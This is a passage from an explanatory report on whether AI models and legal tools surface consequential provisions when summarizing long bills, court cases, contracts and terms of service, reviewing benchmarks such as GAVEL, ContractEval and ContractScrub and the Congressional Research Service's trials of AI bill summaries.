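| GPT-5 | 400K | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200K | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200K | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 |
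| GPT-oss 20B | 128K | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 131K | 63.0 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 131K | 66.1 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 262K | 69.3 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 128K | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128K | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 |

Even the best model left out about 40% of what the experts had included, although the prompt defined all 26 items. A summary requested without those definitions would probably omit more. Ten of the twelve models had higher precision than recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. The gap between precision and recall probably understates this difference, because a true detail that the expert chose not to mention also lowers precision. A precision of 67% therefore does not mean that a third of the details were invented.

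Recall fell for every model as the cases got longer. For models with small context windows, this was partly because the software trimmed the end of each document to make the case fit. GPT-oss 20B received only about a quarter of each 512,000-token case, and its recall was 22 points lower on those cases than on the shortest ones. But GPT-4.1 received the full text and its recall still fell 18 points, so most of the decline probably has other causes.

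One likely cause of the decline is that the models didn't write much longer summaries for longer cases. The experts' summaries grew from an average of 470 words for the shortest cases to 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. A summary less than half as long as the expert's will miss a lot even if the model processes every page perfectly. The study can't separate the effect of brevity from that of poor use of long inputs.

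A checklist can't cover everything that matters, so GAVEL also scores *residual facts*, which are facts in a summary that fall outside the 26 checklist items. About 78% of the experts' summaries contained some, with an average of 6.8 per summary. This part of the test is the closest to the problem of riders, because nobody told the models which extra facts to include. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' choices best, scoring 17.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5 at 16.7. No other model scored above 10.5. But many residual facts are minor, such as a case being closed, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models missed something consequential.

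These facts also have little influence on GAVEL's overall score:

overall = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist + r × residual] + 0.1 × style

Here *r* is the share of the expert's summary that falls outside the checklist, and it averages 11%. The last term rewards writing that resembles the expert's. A model that missed every residual fact would therefore lose only about 10 points out of 100.

### Rare, late and scattered facts

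The largest gaps were in rare items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three settlement items. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and those terms usually appeared near the end of the documents and were not repeated.

Models found much more of this information when they were asked for it directly. Dou and colleagues had smaller models read the cases in 16,000-token chunks and fill in the checklist one item at a time. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the summaries by the top five models, and 37 points higher for settlements. There were also more false entries, because a mistake made in one chunk tended to stay on the list. The result suggests that current methods could have found many of the facts missing from the summaries, but this was an extraction task, so it doesn't show that summarizing in chunks would work as well.

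Elaraby and Litman also looked at position in their study of small models and Canadian judgments. Their method, ARC, breaks each important sentence into small facts and has a model label each one as covered, missing or misstated. A summary's score is the average share of facts covered across those sentences. In their example, a summary of a search warrant case covers one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the judge's reasons, and both in the conclusion, so it scores (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56.

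The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the judgments, while human-written summaries showed no such pattern. Coverage was also lower when the important sentences came later, but only weakly, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.21 across the eight models on the full set of cases. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in coverage. Correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so it would miss much of a U-shaped effect.

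Elaraby and Litman attribute some of the omissions to scattering, since the important sentences make up under 8% of a judgment. They also tested scientific articles, in which arguments fill 74% of the text. The best model scored 0.81 on the articles, almost the same as the human summaries, but 0.73 on the judgments, where the human summaries scored 0.98. However, when the same grading model checked individual facts, it found 35% to 50% of the important ones missing from the summaries of scientific articles, no better than the 28% to 47% for the judgments. The clearest difference is that people handled scattered arguments much better than models did.

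Position is hard to isolate in real documents because it usually goes together with content. Contracts, for example, tend to put definitions near the beginning and miscellaneous provisions at the end. In the judgments Elaraby and Litman studied, the issues came early and the conclusions late, yet the models covered conclusions best, so content evidently mattered more than position. News is an extreme case because the main facts usually come first. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a summarizer that scored 40.08 for word overlap with human summaries using only sentence positions, compared with 41.31 for the full system. If models rarely report late clauses, they could therefore be omitting whatever comes at the end, or omitting miscellaneous provisions wherever they appear. To find out which, researchers have to put the same clause in different places.

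### Whether newer models still have the problem

All the models in the GAVEL table date from 2025 and are now well behind the leading systems. The position effect in question answering has since become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the passage with the answer at five points among 20 passages. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy still formed a faint U shape across positions, which flattened further when DeepSeek's models reasoned before answering. The test was fairly easy, though, because the other 19 passages were chosen at random and were unrelated to the question.

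*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that position made little difference when open models summarized several news articles together. Changing which article came first typically changed the word overlap with a reference summary by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the inputs were short, and word overlap would barely change if a summary lost a single sentence.

Length is still a problem for some recent models. One task in ATLAS gives a model a long conversation in which the user makes the same request eight times, and asks it to reproduce one of the replies. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 out of 100 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but 47 when the average included inputs of up to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50. Across all tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell least, by 8.5%. Task difficulty also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context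 Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on easy tasks with long inputs but much worse as the tasks got harder.

We can learn little about summaries from these tests. Huang and colleagues left open-ended summarizing out of ATLAS because they considered automatic scores for long summaries unreliable. The best recent evidence is indirect. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries of scientific papers by people and by models, and found that people's summaries were rated more informative by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third. A current model summarizing a 200,000-token bill is probably less likely to miss a rider because of the page it appears on than a model was in 2023. The bill's length still matters, because a 300-word summary has no more room for the rider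 than it did then.

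## Do AI summaries of bills report the provision that matters?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research arm, writes the official bill summaries on Congress.gov, including the one that put the AI moratorium ahead of the $500 million. It has a large backlog of bills without summaries. On 25 June 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the resulting summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026).

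The number of summaries involved is unclear. Legis1, a political news service, puts it at 3,000, which would mean that fewer than 90 passed. FedScoop gives only the number of bills. If six models had each summarized 1,000 bills, they would have produced 6,000 summaries, so if 3,000 is right, an average of only three models summarized each bill.

### Why 3% is not an omission rate

A summary could fail because of a wrong date, a muddled sentence or a partisan-sounding adjective and still report every provision that matters. Neither account of the hearing breaks the failures down by standard, so the 97% failure rate doesn't show how often AI summaries leave out an important provision.

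A low overall pass rate doesn't even require a very low score on any one standard. Suppose a summary has to meet all four, and that meeting one has no bearing on meeting the others. If *p* is the chance of meeting each standard, then:

p⁴ = 0.03, so p ≈ 0.42

If the standards were independent, models that met each one 42% of the time would produce the reported result. That figure is only an illustration, since the standards probably overlap and a summary that gets the facts wrong is more likely to be incoherent too. The reported result is consistent with almost any share of summaries leaving out something important.

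The 3% that passed may also have omissions, because a reviewer can notice a missing rider only by reading the whole bill. CRS analysts may well have done that, since summarizing bills is their job. Still, the risks Donfried listed at the hearing were outdated information, hallucinations, bias and distortions. An omission could count as a distortion, but most of these risks concern what a summary contains.

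The kind of bill also matters. Donfried said CRS mostly needs help with bills that never reach the floor. Many of those are short and deal with one subject, so they have no rider to miss. Even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence that a model can find the provision that matters in a 1,000-page omnibus bill.

Some of the six models must also be old. In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then the interim director of CRS, said the service was developing five generative models for bill summaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). The Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Reports* (2024) describe even earlier experiments at the Library of Congress, which CRS belongs to. Pooling two years of results hides any improvement over that time. An overall pass rate of 2.5%, for example, could come from six models that all failed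 about equally or, if each model wrote the same number of summaries, from five that passed none and a newest model that passed 15%.

### What CRS planned next

CRS planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The comparison should show more clearly how current systems perform. It would be more useful if the reviewers recorded why each summary failed, with a separate entry for missing provisions.

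In the meantime, CRS is breaking the work into smaller steps. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried said, in an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration. One of the first steps is to identify the bills heading for a vote so that analysts can summarize those first, which Donfried thought an AI tool could do well. Analysts would still decide what each summary says, which is probably safer when a major bill contains a rider.

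Training a model specifically to summarize bills depends on funding. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) requests $5.446 million for a shared AI platform, with $1.622 million and five staff going to CRS. The first model trained on the platform would use legislative data. In *Statement of Robert R. Newlen* (2026), Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, told appropriators that bill summaries were the Library's top priority for AI and that it had so far worked only with existing public models.

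A model trained on past CRS summaries might learn to go through a long bill section by section, as CRS does. That would help with riders, because each section would get at least a line. The model would also learn from the gaps in those summaries, such as the missing text for the nursing home staffing rule in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson criticized CRS's standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing" on behalf of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, arguing that no AI system can meet it. While CRS holds to that standard, thousands of bills have no summary. Wilson also warned that a custom model bought through a multiyear contract would be out of date before anyone used it.

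Wilson has a point about the backlog, since the alternative to an imperfect summary of an obscure bill is often no summary. But when the summary page is empty, readers at least know they have to open the bill. They may not realize this if they find a fluent summary that omits the rider, especially an official one, which carries more authority than a chatbot's. The case for a lower standard is therefore strongest for short bills, where a reader can check the summary against the text in a few minutes, and weakest for omnibus bills.

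### Summaries already in use

Congressional staff have not waited for CRS. At the June hearing, the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool built by the office of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican. It summarizes newly introduced bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement for less than a dollar per analysis. Steil's opening statement, published by the Committee on House Administration, includes the price but no accuracy figure. The House has also been rolling out Microsoft Copilot, and Wilson says staff at training sessions often feel unsure what they are allowed to do with AI.

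The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, said that "most staff" use AI. She was explaining why an amendment summary submitted to the House Rules Committee contained the words "Claude responded". Someone had evidently pasted in a model's answer without editing it. We don't know whether anyone compared the summary with the amendment, or whether the summary left anything out. An office that submits an amendment usually knows what is in it, but colleagues may rely on the summary, so an omission could mislead people who never used the model.

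Commercial services use AI summaries on a much larger scale. Politico announced AI-generated bill summaries for its Pro subscribers in January 2024. CRS reviewed some examples, and Newlen said they "did not pass the test", FedScoop reported that year. The tracking service BillTrack50 has summarized every bill in its database, including those from past sessions. Its model works from the bill's title, the state's summary and the full text, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assist*. The state's summary could help if it mentions an unusual provision. If it doesn't, the title and summary both describe the bill's main subject, which may lead the model to emphasize that subject even more over a rider in the full text.

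LexisNexis, which runs the legislative tracker State Net, uses a more structured format. Each summary has an overview and may list key changes, compliance requirements, the people or entities affected, and any penalties. A summary in this format is plausibly more likely to include a rider than a single paragraph is. The AI moratorium, for example, would fit under "entities affected" because it applied to states, unlike most of the bill. However, LexisNexis gives no error rates in its description of the feature.

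### Which bills are too long

State Net generates AI summaries only for texts between 1,500 and 500,000 characters long, a range that LexisNexis says covers more than 95% of its bills. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act has roughly 150,000 words. At about six characters a word, including spaces, that is about 900,000 characters, nearly twice the limit.

State Net also excludes budget bills, whatever their length. Together these rules exclude many of the bills most likely to contain riders. In the 95% figure, a two-page bill to rename a bridge counts as much as a thousand-page bill that rewrites the tax code, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the law State Net's AI summaries cover.

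Excluding these bills is better than cutting them to fit. When State Net can't generate an AI summary, it shows users its traditional summary, which may also have omissions but doesn't come from a model that received only half of the bill.

Most federal bills would fit within State Net's limit. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) collected 3,653 documents from several levels of government for *AI-Voyager*, a system for exploring laws and proposals about AI. The federal bills among them average 136 pages per version, or about 118,000 characters at the density of the House bill. That is well below the limit, and a few very long bills may be raising the average.

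### What BillSum rewards

Researchers have mostly tested bill summarizers on texts far shorter than an omnibus bill. The standard collection, BillSum, includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters. Anastassia Kornilova and Vlad Eidelman released it in 2019 with 22,218 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California, each paired with a summary written by a person. The summaries of the federal bills come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

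The table converts these lengths to pages at the density of the House bill:

| Text | Characters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bills in BillSum | 20,000 | 23 |
| Average federal bill version in AI-Voyager | 118,000 | 136 |
| State Net's upper limit | 500,000 | 575 |
| House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act | 900,000 | 1,038 |

The House bill is about 45 times as long as the longest bills in BillSum. A model can do well on BillSum without choosing among hundreds of unrelated provisions.

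Length is only part of the problem. The usual way to score a summary against a reference is ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words or phrases. One common version is:

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

A 200-word reference summary might include the sentence "The bill stops states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years." A model that reproduces the other 189 words exactly but leaves out that sentence would score 2 × 189 ÷ (189 + 200), or 97%. A second model that reports the moratorium but rewords the rest, so that only 120 of its 200 words match, would score 60%, even though its summary would have been much more useful to Greene.

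The incentive is worse when the reference leaves out the rider. Suppose a 100-word summary shares 60 words with a 100-word reference, for a score of 60%. If the model adds the eleven-word sentence about the moratorium and none of those words produces another match, the score falls to 2 × 60 ÷ (111 + 100), or 57%, even though the added sentence is important and true.

This can happen even when the reference is written carefully. A model that reported the suspended staffing rule would have lost points against the official summary of the House bill. That bill is too long and too recent to be in BillSum, but CRS wrote both its summary and BillSum's references for federal bills. Comparing meanings instead of words would remove the unfair penalty for paraphrasing, but a model could still lose points for reporting a provision that the reference omits.

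Even a very good scoring method can hide missed riders if it reports only an average. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, published *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), with results for its own models and several competitors. Ten large models scored between 82.5% and 90.0% on legal summarization. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, scored 89.4%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.3%. With scores this close, a model that misses every rider could easily rank above one that handles them perfectly. If one document in 50 contained a rider, a model that scored zero on all of those documents would lose at most two points overall, and slightly better scores on the other documents could make up the difference.

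### Reading a bill from different standpoints

Summarizing a bill for everyone requires guessing what readers care about. AI-Voyager instead lets readers view a bill through one of five "lenses": AI developer, civilian, policymaker, philosopher, or "alignment agent", which covers the tools and public services a bill could support. For example, the civilian lens focuses on everyday effects, and the policymaker lens on legal mechanisms and institutions' duties. All five use the same text and citations.

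Gaikwad and colleagues tested the system with 24 people, including six in pilot sessions, who knew little about the two AI bills they were given. Each person explored bills with and without the lenses. When asked what they would change, participants mostly asked how the provisions would work in practice, including what a bill covered, how its licensing and data retention rules would operate, and who would enforce it.

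The results offer some support for the idea that a reader's standpoint affects what they notice. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that the lenses, the system's suggested questions and its citations shaped what people explored and trusted. But participants also chose lenses for the kind of explanation they wanted, so someone might pick "philosopher" to get a more reflective answer, not to find different provisions. Exploring a bill about AI is also easier than finding an AI clause in a tax bill. To show that lenses help readers find riders, researchers would have to compare how often people find the same out-of-place provision with and without a lens.

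Participants took citations as a sign that an answer was based on the bill, but rarely opened them to check. Even a reader who opened every citation would find only the passages that the system cited, and a rider left out of the summary would have no citation.

AI-Voyager's technical results concern questions that somebody has already thought to ask, and its methods are unlikely to surface a rider when a user asks only for the main points. On 360 new questions that required finding the right documents first, the system retrieved an average of 83.0% of the relevant passages, compared with 80.5% for the best competing method. On a separate benchmark with the documents fixed in advance, it retrieved 99.1%. Recall fell to 73.7% without repeated searches, and to 76.5% without the step that checked each statement against the source and could trigger another search if a statement was unsupported.

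### An antitrust exemption in the defense bill

The annual defense policy bill is a natural place for riders because lawmakers treat it as must-pass. In September, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption could let AI companies cooperate in ways that would otherwise be legally risky. Whatever became of the exemption, a test of bill summaries should check whether they report provisions like it.

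The antitrust exemption is harder to summarize than the moratorium in one respect. Defense bills often contain other AI provisions, such as military research programs, so a summarizer can easily generalize over the whole group. "The bill includes several measures on artificial intelligence" would be true but useless to a legislator who cares about competition. "The bill addresses antitrust rules for AI companies" is closer, but omits whether the rules get stricter or looser. "The bill exempts AI companies from antitrust law" gives the direction but overstates the exemption, which was narrow. To report the clause, a summary has to state who gets the exemption, what they may now do together, and the limits of that permission.

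Measuring a bill's emphasis would not be enough either. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five attributes, including national security and antitrust. The tool was designed to compare proposals whose main subject is AI, and it makes sense for that purpose. A full defense bill would probably score very high on national security and very low on antitrust. Both scores would describe the bill fairly, but together they would draw a reader's attention away from the exemption.

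The number we need is simpler than any of these scores:

surfacing rate = summaries that correctly state the rider's effect ÷ all summaries of bills that contain the rider

Neither the published CRS result nor a BillSum score provides this number, and AI-Voyager's retrieval scores measure something else. The closest evidence is Dou and colleagues' test of facts outside a checklist, which used court cases. Even a small direct test on bills would be informative. If summaries of 50 versions of real bills with known riders left out 20 of the riders, a legislative office would learn more from that result than from another point on an average score.

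Summarizing what changed between versions of a defense bill could be an easy way to find some riders. Lawmakers negotiate these bills through several versions, and a provision that makes up 0.3% of the whole text may be most of what changed since the last one. A summary of the changes therefore has far less other material to cover. State Net already generates a new summary for each qualifying version, and those summaries can include the key changes from the previous one. This won't help with a rider that was in the first version, or with one added in a late rewrite that replaces half of the bill at once.

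## Do models find the clause that matters in contracts and terms of service?

Commercial contracts are much more alike than omnibus bills, so researchers can list in advance the clauses a careful reader would look for. As a result, there are far more test results for contracts than for bills. But in nearly all of those tests, the prompt named a type of clause or hinted at an error, so the model did not have to identify what mattered unaided.

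### Clauses that somebody asks about

The standard collection of labeled contracts is the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. It contains contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages that belong to each of 41 categories.

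Some categories are routine, such as the parties' names and the agreement date. Others could change the price of a deal or end it, such as whether one side's liability has no cap, whether a party has promised not to compete, or whether the other side can leave if the company changes hands. The list suits a lawyer checking a company's contracts before a client buys the company, but it suits the bakery owner less well because none of the 41 categories covers personal guarantees. A model could answer every CUAD question about the bakery's contract correctly without the owner learning that the house was at risk.

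In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used CUAD's questions to test 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a whole contract and a question, told it to act as a junior legal assistant, and asked it to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause." The test set has 4,128 questions about 102 contracts. For about 70% of the questions, the contract has no relevant clause.

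An answer counted as correct only if it contained the entire passage that the annotators had marked. The main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Jaccard similarity measures how closely the copied text matches the marked passage:

Jaccard = words in both the answer and the passage ÷ words in either

If the passage has 20 words and the model returns a 50-word paragraph that contains it, the answer counts as fully correct for F1 but has a Jaccard score of about 0.4. Across the 19 models, F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.64 and Jaccard from 0.13 to 0.51.

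The table shows how often each of five models answered "no related clause" when the contract had one. This "wrong denial" rate is the measure closest to an omission rate. The last two columns are estimates based on the published scores.

| Model | F1 | Jaccard | Wrong denials | Clauses returned in full | Text returned when no clause existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.472 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% |
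| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.458 | 2.5% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.506 | 1.1% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 0.475 | 0.303 | 30.6% | 35% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.0% | 31% | 85% |

The estimates are possible because Liu and colleagues also report F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. Together the two scores determine precision and recall:

1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall = 2 ÷ F1

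1 ÷ precision + 4 ÷ recall = 5 ÷ F2

GPT-4.1's F2 was 0.672, which gives a recall of 69% and a precision of 60%. The last column is calculated from these figures and the share of questions that had no clause to find.

Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, never wrongly reported that a clause was missing, which Liu and colleagues call impressive. But it also copied out text for about 85% of the questions that had nothing to find, and a model that almost always returns text will almost never report a clause as missing. Qwen3 8B AWQ, a compressed version of another small model, rarely returned text when there was nothing to find, but it reported nearly a third of the existing clauses as missing.

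GPT-4.1's 7% also makes it look better than it was, because for roughly another quarter of the clauses it returned text that lacked some or all of the marked passage. The missing words could be trivial, or they could be an exception that reverses the clause.

Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help. Reasoning cut Qwen3 8B AWQ's wrong denials from 30.6% to 12.5%, but the share of clauses the model returned in full also fell, from 35% to about 13%.

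Scores vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the highest overall F1, scored around 0.9 on governing law and the parties' names, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice a party must give to stop a renewal. These clauses are rare, so each score depends on a handful of contracts, and the rule about complete passages is hard to meet for long clauses. Still, a business that misses a notice period may have to pay for another year. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a case study of one extraction model, measures how many passages a tool recovers separately from how much unnecessary text it returns, because a single overall score can't show both.

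Even a perfect score on all 41 questions would not show which clauses a model would include in a summary. On average, a contract in the test set has clauses in about twelve of the categories (30% of 41). To write a short summary, a model has to choose among those clauses and everything that CUAD doesn't cover, and ContractEval doesn't test that choice.

### One missed clause in a commercial test

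A most-favored-nation clause promises a customer terms at least as good as any other customer's. It can bind whoever later buys the supplier, so lawyers look for it before an acquisition. CUAD has a category for it.

In the Vals Legal AI Report, a 2025 comparison of commercial legal tools, three of four tools missed a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause in a data-extraction task. The clause required a software contractor to give the client access to its staff on terms "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer." Waisberg, in *'Missed-MFN-Gate' and AI Contract Review*, identifies the three tools as Harvey, Vincent AI and Oliver. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and a human lawyer both found the clause.

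Waisberg is the chief executive of Zuva, which sells a competing product, so he has an interest in the result. He reports that Zuva's tool found the clause in every version he tried of the 79-page contract. He also says that, as far as he knows, the vendors ran their own tools in the Vals study, which would make the misses more surprising.

This result covers one clause in one contract, so "three out of four" is not an estimate of how often such tools fail. The whole extraction task had 30 questions about 29 documents. The label is also debatable, because the clause covers access to staff and doesn't mention price, which many people would expect a most-favored-nation clause to cover.

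Waisberg then tried GPT-4o on the same contract. At first it reported no such clause, even after he pasted the cleaned text into the prompt. Later the same day, it quoted the clause word for word and called it the closest thing to a most-favored-nation provision in the agreement. But it still concluded that the contract had no explicit clause of that kind, and it offered to draft one. A lawyer who read only the conclusion would have gotten the wrong answer, even though the clause was quoted a few paragraphs above.

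### Errors that researchers put into contracts

Other studies test whether models can find flaws in contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make more than 7,500 altered contracts from CUAD and another collection, ContractNLI. There are five types of alteration: ambiguous wording, missing information, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each type has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, for a total of ten kinds of flaw.

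The researchers used Gemini to filter out weak alterations. Three specialists in language technology then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.6% of it. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but lawyers did not check the alterations one by one.

In the simplest task, four models received original and altered contracts and answered yes or no to whether each contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 90–96% of the altered CUAD contracts, depending on the kind of flaw, but its accuracy was only 47–50%. In the test where missing information made the altered contracts internally inconsistent, its published scores imply that about half of the contracts were altered and that it also answered yes for about 95% of the originals. Answering yes every time would have been about as accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest accuracy on the CUAD contracts, at 54.7%.

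The models' true performance may be slightly better than measured, because real contracts contain mistakes, and a model that reports a discrepancy in an "unaltered" contract could be right.

A harder task required the model to quote the flawed passage, explain the problem and name any law it broke. The quotation counted if it shared at least one sentence with the altered passage. Another model then graded the explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and legal reasoning, and decided whether it matched the real flaw. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models often missed subtle flaws and had even more trouble justifying the ones they found. The other two models were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, so these results describe cheap or old systems.

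A contract can be dangerous because of a clause it lacks. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a dispute over work for a casino, in which the contract had no waiver of consequential damages, such as lost profits. The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contractor's fee. A summary could describe every clause of such a contract without mentioning the danger. To report it, a model has to compare the contract with what similar contracts usually include. Arbel and Hoffman's experiments with hidden clauses suggest that current models have a lot of information about what is usual, but not that they would provide it without being asked.

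*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tests models on contracts that experienced lawyers wrote by hand. The task is "scrubbing," the last check of an agreement before signing, and the errors include misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. The score is macro-average recall, the share of errors found in each category, averaged across categories. For example, a model that found 72 of 90 misused terms but only 2 of 10 wrong references would have found 74% of all the errors, but its macro-average recall would be (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 50%. This measure gives rare kinds of error the same weight as common ones, but it doesn't penalize false alarms.

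According to the *ContractScrub* abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, only one model scored above 0.60. The abstract that Bang and colleagues posted in August also singles out one model, but for reaching 0.75. Both can be true if one model did much better than the rest. A separate run by Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, where the benchmark originated, gives scores for named models:

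| Model | ContractScrub score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 |

Two models score above 60 here, so the setup or the selection of models must have differed. Models from 2026 still missed at least a quarter of the errors in a task that a patient junior lawyer can do.

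A wrong cross-reference can be expensive, for example if it stops a liability cap from applying to the clause it should limit. But a scrubbing tool that caught every error would still not flag the landlord's right to end the bakery's lease on 60 days' notice, because that clause contains no error.

### Unfair and unfavorable terms

For terms of service, the best-known list of bad clauses comes from CLAUDETTE, a research project on detecting unfair terms automatically. Its legal experts labeled clauses under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Four of its eight categories cover clauses that let the company limit its liability, end the service, change the terms, or remove the user's content. The other four are compulsory arbitration, the company's choice of court, the company's choice of which country's law applies, and treating use of the service as acceptance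 of the terms.

In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, definitions of all eight categories and asked it to classify 350 clauses. It identified 162 of the 171 unfair clauses (94.7%), but it also flagged about 74 of the 179 lawful ones, so its precision was only 68.6%. It wrongly flagged more than half of the lawful clauses about liability or the scope of the service. The researchers had chosen lawful clauses that contain the same trigger words as unfair ones, so the false alarm rate on ordinary text should be lower. But unfair clauses are also much rarer in ordinary text, making up 10.7% of the full test collection compared with 49% of this sample.

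A clause that is unfair under the directive isn't necessarily consequential. Few people would give up a music app because Irish law governs the contract. Some very expensive terms also don't fit any of the eight categories. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that offered a gadget for free. By accepting its terms, buyers signed up for a fitness app at $86 a month. The subscription renewed until they canceled, and it didn't appear on the payment page. The site operated for at least a year without a warning from any major browser.

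To find out how common such terms are, Tsai and colleagues built TermMiner, a system that collected 1.9 million terms from 8,979 English-language shopping sites. GPT-4o picked out those with financial consequences and then those that looked unfavorable to the customer. Other software grouped similar terms, and the researchers and GPT-4o named the groups. To judge what was unfavorable, the researchers used the US Federal Trade Commission's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm, consumers can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

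The result is a list of 22 types in four categories:

| Category | Examples from real sites |
|---|---|
| Purchase and billing | A free trial that turns into a $275.40 yearly plan; a $100 charge for each message over a limit |
| After the purchase | Refunds only as coupons; an 8% restocking fee |
| Closing or recovering an account | Loss of the whole balance after 12 months without activity |
| Legal | A $200 hourly fee for producing documents; a waiver of the right to join a class action |

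This is much closer to a list of consequential clauses than CUAD or CLAUDETTE, at least for shoppers, but it still has gaps. Tsai and colleagues discuss Celsius, a cryptocurrency company whose terms said that customers could lose their deposits if it went bankrupt. It did, and a judge ruled based on those terms that the company owned the customers' coins. That clause would have mattered more to most customers than any restocking fee, but it has no type of its own on the list.

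The researchers then built TermLens, a browser extension that warns shoppers about these terms. On a payment page, it flags only the terms that the page does not display, which is a simple way to account for what the shopper expects. The researchers assume that no site has written its terms to mislead the model.

To test detection, Tsai and colleagues used 245 terms that they had labeled by hand, 126 unfavorable and 119 benign. These are the results for GPT-4o:

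| What the model had | Unfavorable terms caught | Benign terms flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of "unfavorable financial term" | 72.6% | 58.6% | 61.4 |
| The list of types, with explanations | 96.6% | 34.4% | 82.5 |
| Extra training on 244 labeled terms | 92.1% | 2.3% | 94.6 |

GPT-4o was not much better than chance at telling unfavorable terms from benign ones when it was given only a definition, but it caught nearly all of the unfavorable terms when it was given the list. The size of this improvement is slightly uncertain because the published scores in the first row are identical for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which may be a copying error. Other models also caught more unfavorable terms with the list, but most flagged more benign terms too.

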